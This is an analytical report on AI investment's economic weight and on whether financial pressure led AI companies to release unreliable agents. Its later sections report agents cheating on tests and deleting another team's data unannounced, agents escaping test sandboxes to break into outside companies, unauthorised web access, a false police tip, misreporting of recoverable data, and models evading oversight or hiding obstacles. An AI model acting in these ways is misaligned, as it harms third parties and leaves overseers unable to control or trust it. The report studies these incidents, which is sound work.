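The highest estimates of AI's contribution to growth do not subtract imports. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that the American economy, excluding investment in data centres and information technology, grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Ramzanali credits AI-related investment with over 90% of growth in those months. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) attributes 80% of the rise in private domestic demand to data centres and related technology. Private domestic demand is what a country's households and companies buy, wherever it is made, so an imported chip counts in full.

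These percentages also look large because growth was weak. A contribution of one percentage point is about 90% of growth when the economy grows by 1.1%, but 25% when it grows by 4%.

A year later, Furman (2026) tried to answer the third commentator's question in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened if spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction had kept to its 2015 to 2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. In the model, construction workers then spend their wages and raise GDP further, but the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment. These two effects seem to roughly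 cancel out, because his final estimate is that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the buildout brought the total to 0.6%, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

Furman's 0.3% is the amount the buildout had added to the size of the economy after a little over two years, so it isn't directly comparable to a share of one half-year's growth. If GDP grew by about 2.2% a year throughout that period, as it did in 2025, it rose by roughly 5% in total. The buildout would then account for about 6% of that growth, or 12% including the effect of share prices.

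Josh Bivens reached a fairly similar answer without a model, in the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* He found that a broad group of categories AI might affect, including software, research, computers and data centres, together added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025. The same categories had added 0.4 points in an average year between 2007 and 2019, before the AI boom, so he attributes only the extra 0.35 or so to AI. That figure still includes imports, which Bivens thinks could easily make up a third or more of the equipment. Removing a third from the whole 0.35 would leave about 0.23.

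| Estimate | Period | Leaves out imports? | Leaves out normal technology spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of growth (Ramzanali) | First half of 2025 | No | No |
| 80% of the rise in private domestic demand (World Economic Forum) | First half of 2025 | No | No |
| About 0.35 points of growth (Bivens) | First half of 2025 | No | Yes |
| GDP about 0.3% higher (Furman) | Mid-2024 to late 2026 | Yes | Yes |
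| GDP about 0.6% higher, including share prices (Furman) | Mid-2024 to late 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Furman's model may still understate how much other investment the boom has crowded out. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell by 22% in a year. If the boom caused much of that by raising interest rates and hiring scarce workers, ending it would free money and labour for other uses. Bivens instead blames the weakness in 2025 on tariffs and other policy uncertainty. In that case, other investment would not recover quickly after the boom ended.

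Neither economist counts what people produce by using AI, which might eventually matter far more than the construction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far. They also find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other components enough to raise overall inflation, which officials should weigh against the boom's benefits.

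If the buildout stopped and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. The University of Hawaiʻi's *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports that the university's economists reached the same general conclusion. Furman warns that this is only one model and that it treats a bust as a boom in reverse. Real busts can be worse because frightened investors may stop lending to anyone.

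### Share prices and household spending

About half of Furman's 0.6% comes from the stock market. Seven companies account for around two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. People whose shares have gone up tend to spend more of their income. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of extra yearly spending for each extra dollar of wealth.

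Federal Reserve staff estimate that a one-dollar change in stock wealth changed yearly consumer spending by 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn. A $1 trillion fall in share values would therefore cut yearly spending by $34 billion at the 2000 rate and $26 billion at the 2019 rate. The staff connect the lower rate to the growing concentration of wealth, since very rich people can lose a lot of money without spending less. Chinn applied the 2019 rate to about $3 trillion of losses in a single week that autumn and got a fall of $80 billion, out of the roughly $22.5 trillion that American consumers spend a year.

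But shares and mutual funds now make up about 31% of households' net worth, up from 26% in 2000. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, finds that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market over time. This may be compatible with the staff's finding that each dollar of stock wealth now affects spending less. If shareholdings have grown much faster than spending, a 25% fall in share prices can reduce spending by a larger percentage than it did in 2000, even if each dollar lost has a smaller effect. Mitra and Rapach count five falls of more than 25% in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since the middle of the last century. They simulate falls of 25%, 35% and 50%, and expect the resulting drop in consumption to be large by historical standards.

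Economists disagree more about the wealth effect than about imports. Bigot and Espic, in a study for the French central bank, estimate that rising share prices caused about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 (described in Chinn, *An AI Boom Reversal*, Econbrowser, 2026). Consumption is roughly two-thirds of GDP, so this would add about 0.7 points to GDP growth in one year. That is more than twice what Furman attributes to AI shares over two years, partly because it includes gains on all shares, not just those from the AI boom.

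According to Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026), Furman has since argued for a much smaller effect, with each dollar of stock wealth adding only about 1 cent to yearly spending since the pandemic. His reason is that consumption is not unusually high as a share of GDP despite years of rising share prices. If he is right, the stock-market half of his earlier estimate is probably too big. Baker, who has long warned of an AI bubble, uses the conventional 3 cents. At that rate, a 30% fall in share prices would destroy $24 trillion of wealth and cut yearly spending by $720 billion, a little over 2% of GDP. He thinks this would almost certainly cause a recession when combined with the end of the building boom.

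Baker attributes the missing consumption to people spending the money on houses. National accounts treat buying a home as saving and count an estimate of what it would rent for as consumption. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20% more than rents, so homeowners may feel that they are spending far more than the accounts record. Counting that extra 20% as consumption would add about $530 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. Baker calls this speculative. If he is right, a crash would also hurt the housing market, as owners sold homes to cover their losses, and falling house prices would reduce spending further.

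The people most exposed to a fall in share prices also do the most spending. Fortune (2025) cites research by the rating agency Moody's in which the top 10% of earners accounted for half of consumer spending. In *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, Pringle (2026) reports that the Moody's economist Mark Zandi worries that the spending of the well-off depends on share prices staying high. But the well-off can also most easily keep spending after a loss, so the concentration of spending makes the effect of a fall harder to predict.

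### What a $20 trillion loss assumes

Ramzanali warns that a crash like the dot-com one could erase over $20 trillion of American household wealth. The figure comes from an October 2025 article in the Economist by Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the IMF. She applied the proportional fall that followed the 2000 peak, when the market lost about half its value, to today's much larger holdings, rather than forecasting what AI shares will do.

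The arithmetic is plausible. Bivens put household shareholdings at about $40 trillion, and half of that is $20 trillion. Holdings have grown since then, by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Peck and Phillips (2026) in *AI wealth effect*. A fall by half would now erase more than $20 trillion, but a $20 trillion loss would undo less than two quarters of growth at that rate.

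A loss of wealth also doesn't reduce income or production by the same amount. The table shows how much yearly spending would fall for three sizes of loss and three estimates of the wealth effect, with GDP at about $33 trillion.

| Loss of household wealth | At 1 cent per dollar | At 2.6 cents | At 3.4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | $30 billion (0.1% of GDP) | $78 billion (0.2%) | $102 billion (0.3%) |
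| $10 trillion | $100 billion (0.3%) | $260 billion (0.8%) | $340 billion (1.0%) |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion (0.6%) | $520 billion (1.6%) | $680 billion (2.1%) |

A $20 trillion loss could therefore slow growth or cause a recession, depending on a number for which economists' estimates differ by a factor of three. The table's figures also apply only if the loss lasts. The value of household shareholdings fell by $7.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2022, but it later recovered, and no recession followed.

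Ramzanali compares the danger with 2008, when households lost $17 trillion, or 26% of their wealth. Bivens gives two reasons to expect less damage this time. About half of the 2008 loss was in housing, and a dollar of housing wealth affects spending at least twice as much as a dollar of shares. Mortgage debt had also spread through the banks, so one firm's losses caused another's. When the dot-com companies failed, shareholders took most of the losses, which did not spread further, although telecoms companies had also borrowed heavily.

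Bivens saw little sign of fragile financing because technology companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits. But his data end in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects the companies' spending to outgrow their cash flow in 2026. Bivens also wrote that the boost from shares and investment, if rounded up generously, came close to 1% of GDP growth, which might be enough to cause a recession if it disappeared quickly.

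### Pensions, private credit and state taxes

GDP does not show who would bear the losses. Ramzanali points out that private credit funds lend money from retirement accounts, life insurers and pension schemes. A saver may not know that their pension depends partly on a data centre's tenant paying rent. Myers West cites a May 2026 warning from the Financial Stability Board, the international body of regulators, that private credit is opaque and often goes to weaker borrowers who already owe a lot.

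Workers with retirement accounts such as American 401(k)s bear any losses directly. After the dot-com crash, seven in ten of these accounts lost a fifth or more of their value. In a traditional pension scheme, the employer promises a fixed income and must make up any shortfall, so losses in a state workers' scheme eventually reach taxpayers. Neither kind of loss lowers GDP by itself, but both would lead voters to complain to their representatives.

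Some governments also depend on tax revenue from technology shares. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, and has many technology workers who receive part of their pay in shares. Its revenue from capital gains swings more than share prices do. If an employee bought shares for $40 and sells them for $100, the taxable gain is $60. If the price falls by 30% before the sale, to $70, the gain is $30, so the tax falls by half. Many owners would also wait for the price to recover before selling, and the state would collect no tax on those gains that year. After the dot-com crash, California's income from taxes on capital gains and share options fell by more than half.

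A state has to keep its budget roughly balanced and cannot borrow as easily in a slump as the federal government can. Officials in California may therefore have more to fear from a fall in AI shares than you would expect from Furman's national figure, even if the average American would barely notice. The countries that make the chips are also exposed, because the $70 that drops out of American GDP in the example adds to their exports.

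### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England says in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that AI investment is supporting global growth but is also a growing source of risk. It calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one market has become more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that AI-related bonds from the hyperscalers will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In October, the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned that the boom could bring market shocks (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026).

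The Bank of England's widest measure of AI financing is just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this includes the hyperscalers' existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to other borrowers. The figure is the amount that could be at risk, not a predicted loss, since the companies expect to pay most of it out of revenue. Bloomberg's count of over $3 trillion was lower mainly because it left out existing debts and leases.

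According to the same report, investors changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings several times in the second half of 2026, but the effects did not spread far between markets, and British banks coped well. The Bank is more worried about several problems arriving at once. Interest rates have risen, possibly in part because AI investment is adding to the demand for capital, and heavily indebted governments have less room to respond to a crisis than they had in 2008.

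The Bank's report gives a reason for stricter rules, although central banks could also use their alarm to argue for lighter ones. It discusses recent incidents in which people struggled to control AI agents, and warns that cyber attacks and operational failures are becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability. Many banks now rely on the same technology and suppliers, so one faulty agent could disrupt several banks at once. Even officials who fear only a crash therefore have a reason to check that the agents inside banks are reliable.

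### Why officials may see more dependence than economists measure

Officials act on what they believe about the economy, and larger estimates of its dependence on AI are easier to find and remember. Furman published his 0.1% figure soon after the half-year it described. He reached 0.3% a year later, using a model with 284 equations and an assumption about imports. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the IMF's magazine, says that without AI, American GDP would have been "markedly weaker". Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* makes a similar claim in its title. Anyone arguing against regulation can quote such claims accurately and still mislead people about what a rule would cost.

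Figures for wealth are just as easy to misread. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports, among the economic obstacles to slowing AI down, that about 40% of the stock market is tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth "rides on those same equities". Chinn estimates that shares of all kinds make up 31% of household net worth, so the one-third probably describes all shares, not only AI ones. If households own AI shares in the same proportion as the market, those shares would be about 40% of 31%, or roughly 12%, of their wealth.

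Suppose, for illustration, that a new testing requirement for AI agents led companies to cut a tenth of the extra data-centre spending that Furman measured. By his estimate, GDP would fall by about 0.03%. If news of the requirement also cut share prices by 5%, shareholders would lose about $4 trillion, based on Baker's figures for the market's size. At 2.6 cents per dollar lost, consumer spending would fall by about $104 billion, or 0.3% of GDP, ten times the effect of the data-centre cuts. An official considering the rule would therefore worry much more about investors' reaction than about construction. But share prices often fall that much without any new rule. The S&P 500 fell by about 5% between early October and mid-November 2026, partly because of scandals involving Nvidia's former chief executive, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending*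 (2026). Jeffrey Korzenik, a bank economist, told Marketplace that only a serious decline would have a big effect on spending.

There is good evidence that officials respond to share prices. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) found that since the mid-1990s the Federal Reserve has tended to ease policy after the stock market does badly. In the records of its policy meetings, negative mentions of the market tended to be followed by cuts in interest rates. The officials mainly feared that consumers would spend less. Michael Brown, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, argued in a note quoted by Fortune that Congress as well as the Federal Reserve now has more reason to support share prices, because the economy relies so heavily on people who own shares.

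But the Federal Reserve responded by cutting interest rates, and it would ordinarily do the same if AI shares fell. With inflation above its target in late 2026, it would have to weigh rate cuts against the risk of higher prices, though a slump in spending would itself reduce inflation. Officials who expected rate cuts to be enough would have little reason to weaken safety rules, even if they believed the highest estimates of AI's share of growth. They would have more reason if they doubted that rate cuts would be enough, for instance because heavily indebted governments could no longer afford to help.

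Public opinion can also weaken officials' support for the industry. Noahpinion cites a Gallup poll, published in May, in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. A member of Congress may therefore hear from an economist that the country needs the buildout and from most constituents that they do not want it nearby, but neither message is about whether AI agents work reliably.

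## What AI companies released, delayed and withheld

Weak oversight of AI companies does harm only if their agents are not yet fit for the work customers give them. Tests and accident reports help show how fit the agents are. It is harder to tell whether financial pressure led companies to release them too early, and the best available evidence is what the companies released, what they held back and the reasons they gave.

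### How often agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues ran agents on two sets of tasks, five times each. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent helps airline customers who want a refund or a different flight. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The published version covers models from as late as mid-2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

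Agents that could do a task often did not do it consistently. Many benchmarks don't measure this because they run each task once. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (0.9⁵). To have a 99% chance of completing 100 such tasks without a failure, it would need to succeed on 99.99% of attempts.

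Agents mostly handled tool failures, but several did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most breaches were mild. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

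*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model, which was not one of Google's, scored 92.4%, so it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once.

Agents that keep notes on past tasks and learn from them are harder still to judge. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two such methods and found that results varied between runs and that improvement depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Earlier papers had often used an order that happened to teach the agent gradually. Customers will not send their requests in a helpful order, so an agent may learn less in an office than it did in the original paper's tests.

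Rabanser and colleagues report their results on Princeton University's public dashboard, the *HAL Reliability Evaluation*. They consider any agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten unacceptable for customer service or database work that nobody checks. By that standard, a company that lets such an agent issue refunds with no check on the amounts is using it too early.

The researchers tested models in their own software, on only two sets of tasks, and used another AI model to judge whether an agent had broken a rule. A company selling a refund agent could cap each payment or send large ones to staff, which would make its product safer than the model alone. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of them use such safeguards.

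### Agents that cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores it, or reach its goal by doing something it should have known was off limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

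OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. These estimates are rough because the test has only 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Gray Swan's margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models that cheated least could therefore change, but they would still rank well below Gemini 3.8 Flash in how often they cheated.

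Google did much better on a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Its newest Gemini models were among the hardest to fool. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its hacking tests tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute and Gray Swan used different tasks, so the difference between this 14% and Gray Swan's 0.8% doesn't measure OpenAI's progress.

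A developer's standing can also change within weeks. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's safety documents, says the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse than Anthropic's models in tests of browsing and office work. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

A model with a low cheating rate can still misbehave in other ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI conceded, in the launch material for GPT-6 Astra, that the model still sometimes tried to evade human oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, in a section on "blocker deception", that in two of OpenAI's tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped them from doing the work. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly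 recognise when someone is testing them, so tests may make them look better behaved than they are.

### Accidents during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how they were being scored.

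Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public, and was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios reports that the agents broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

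Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The partner that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake, while telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until it was gathering records for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a low rate, but Claude was told to hack in all of these tests, and it ran without the safeguards that come with the public versions.

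A further set of cases was milder. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed other limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to notice and report it. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

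The claim about firms concerns agents that reach customers after too little testing, and none of these accidents is an example of that. Most of them happened because of testing, so a company that tested for longer in the same badly sealed environment would have had more. They do show that two leading developers could not always contain their agents on their own premises, and both went on selling closely related models. Companies learn of such cases only by looking, so one that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results will seem more accident-prone than one that never looks. Similarly, the more careful airlines in Rose's study may have reported more incidents.

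### Failures in products

Failures after release have been more frequent and mostly smaller. OpenAI's Operator spent about $31 on a dozen eggs when a Washington Post columnist had asked it only to find cheap ones. Replit's coding assistant did more damage in July 2025, when it deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 business executives and then wrongly told the owner that he could not recover them. In 2024 a New York City chatbot told business owners that some illegal practices were allowed, such as taking a share of their workers' tips.

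Rich companies have also had such failures. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and a service that cloud customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the employee who had given the agent too much access.

In most of these cases, someone other than the developer of the underlying model made the decisive choice. New York's officials, who had no data centres to pay for, chose to offer the public a chatbot. Replit builds its product on other companies' models. Amazon's engineers chose what Kiro could access. OpenAI had released Operator as an early preview to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and had instructed it to ask before buying anything. That is close to the small trial that would be preferable under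 Dixit and Pindyck's theory. If investment pressure explains premature deployment by buyers, it must reach them indirectly, through low prices or salesmanship, and no published study has traced this effect.

These cases reached newspapers because somebody was embarrassed or angry. An agent that refunds $5 too much unnoticed would never appear in such a list, although Rabanser and colleagues' evidence suggests that this kind of failure is typical.

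### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The most direct report of hurried testing is about OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* cited eight people familiar with the company's testing, who said staff and outside testers had recently had only days to look for dangers in its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, while some of those testing the model o3 had less than a week. The sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible, but it would not help with dangers that take a person weeks to find.

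In the same month, OpenAI rewrote its policy for its most dangerous models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Its new policy commits it to match or exceed its competitors' safety work, and to delay only if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors pressed on (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Twelve days before the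 change, Anthropic had announced that it was raising $30 billion from investors, which makes a shortage of cash a less likely reason for dropping the commitment.

Google, the richest of the three, has been hasty too. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a pledge it made at a summit in Seoul.

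The clearest example of one company reacting to another's release came at the end of 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that the memo told staff to postpone other work, including advertising and agents for shopping and health, in order to improve ChatGPT. Advertising was one of the quickest ways for OpenAI to raise revenue, so managers thinking mainly of their bills would probably not have postponed it. The race with Google sped up work on ChatGPT but delayed the release of some agents.

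OpenAI did not slow its releases in 2026. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay on LessWrong, points out that GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had serious problems with cheating, and argues that OpenAI would have had to fix them quickly with new techniques. That is a reasonable doubt about GPT-6 Astra, but Gray Swan's later results for GPT-6.2 suggest that OpenAI did find techniques that worked, at least on those tests.

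These decisions broke few laws because, as Bengio and colleagues note, most of the measures companies take to manage AI risk are voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety policies in 2025, and each could change its own policy.

### Share listings

Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI did the same a week later. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that in the same fortnight Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, and raised paying subscribers' weekly limits on its coding agent by 50%, while OpenAI offered business customers two months of free use of its own coding agent, Codex. The Next Web expects quarterly reporting to push both companies to pursue growth above all else.

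A stock market listing could hurry releases in two ways. Before selling shares, a company wants to show investors fast growth, and offering an agent for free adds users even when it brings in no money. After the sale, analysts publish forecasts, and managers can be tempted to rush a launch that would close a small gap between those forecasts and the company's results, as Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries suggests. Neither effect depends on how much the company has spent on data centres.

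Listing also relieves pressure, since Anthropic will never have to repay the money it raised by selling shares. A company that sells shares must also describe its risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The timing of the Fable 5 release is consistent with wanting to impress investors, but Anthropic had closed a $65 billion funding round about two weeks earlier, so it did not need the revenue that month. It may simply have had a model ready and been competing with OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.5 in late April.

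### Models held back

Anthropic had been more cautious in the spring. On 7 April it revealed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. Its stated reason was the model's ability to hack, which is a different problem from unreliability, because a completely reliable agent could still be dangerous if it did what a criminal asked.

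Some people suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Holding Mythos back from general sale probably also cost little, because chips were so scarce that spring that a large new model would have taken computing capacity away from products that were earning well.

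Two months later Anthropic sold a model of the same class to everyone, as Fable 5. When a customer asks about sensitive matters such as hacking, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The safeguard therefore costs little revenue, and it let Anthropic release a powerful model without waiting for a full solution. The American government was not satisfied and restricted the model three days after its release.

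OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September 2026 is the better test of the claim. Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Both problems would make the model less reliable as an agent.

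OpenAI's finances made it the company that the claim predicts would release the model anyway, and its application to sell shares was pending. If sunk investment always overrode caution, GPT-6.1 Astra would have gone on sale in October.

However, the delay may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and still among the best models available, so customers had little reason to leave. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. After the July break-in, another public accident would have been very expensive, with lawsuits likely and investors watching. As in the earlier worked example, a larger possible loss makes waiting more attractive even to owners who care only about money, so OpenAI's decision is as consistent with financial self-interest as with conscience.

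The decision is also not evidence about the models OpenAI did release. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September while conceding that the model sometimes tried to escape oversight. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. GPT-6 Astra evidently met OpenAI's standard for release, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with less at stake would have set a higher standard.

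OpenAI also paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in. The pause is stronger evidence of restraint than a statement would be, because OpenAI lost time to rivals that did not pause.

### Finances beside safety records

If heavy infrastructure commitments made developers careless, the developers with the largest commitments should have the least reliable agents. Gray Swan's cheating rates are the only recent figures that cover the main companies on the same tasks.

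| Developer | Financial position | Cheating rate on Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion of computing commitments by Altman's count in late 2025, and no large profits from other businesses | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion of computing commitments, close to breaking even, $81.3 billion from its share sale | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% each, Opus 5 14.1% |
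| Google | Large profits from advertising and other businesses | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, with a large data centre that it could not fill and rented to Anthropic | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

Among the first three companies, those under more financial strain have agents that cheat less, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. OpenAI is under the most strain and its agents cheat least, while Google is under the least and has the worst score in the whole test.

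This is weak evidence. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match between financial strain and cheating would occur by chance one time in 24, and a looser match far more often. Differences within one company are also larger than most differences between companies. Google's balance sheet was the same when it trained Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet one cheated in 8% of runs and the other in 63%. Something other than finance, perhaps the model's size or how Google trained it, must explain most of that gap.

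A cheating rate measures how well a company trained its model, which depends only partly on how long it tested, so a skilled team in a hurry can achieve a lower rate than a slower one. OpenAI's score is also for a model it released after shelving another, so the delay may explain the low figure. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and Gray Swan had tested it, the table might look quite different.

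xAI, with its idle computers and an agent that cheated in half of its runs, is the one case that fits the theory of idle capacity. But the order of events may be the other way round, since customers who find a model unreliable go elsewhere and leave the computers idle.

The timing of companies' hurried decisions is better evidence, and it is what race pressure would produce, rather than a shortage of cash. Companies released models close together, whatever their finances. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon dated 10, 12 and 18 November 2026, and reports on OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models dated 17 November. The code red of 2025 followed a rival's launch, not a payment date. Anthropic weakened its main safety promise just after raising money, and gave its competitors as the reason.

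The companies also cite competition, but their stated reasons are weaker evidence, since no company would admit to its lenders that it could not afford to wait. The insiders who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition too, and their accounts are a little stronger because they had no lenders to reassure. However, they may have missed pressure from debt, since engineers who test models see rivals' launches but may never see a loan agreement.

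Investment pressure could also act indirectly, and this evidence cannot rule that out. A lab must stay near the front to charge prices that cover its computing, so falling behind is frightening partly because of its spending commitments. Altman could have declared a code red because Gemini 3 was better, and cared so much about that because of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments. In that case debt would make a company more sensitive to rivals without appearing as a separate cause. Testing this would require comparing how strongly rich and indebted companies react to the same launch, and there are so few launches and companies that the comparison would be little better than guesswork.

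### The calls to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned in a paper that AI might soon build its own successors, and called for a coordinated way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development in all countries. Four days later OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body with the power to slow development, and OpenAI filed papers for a share sale the same day.

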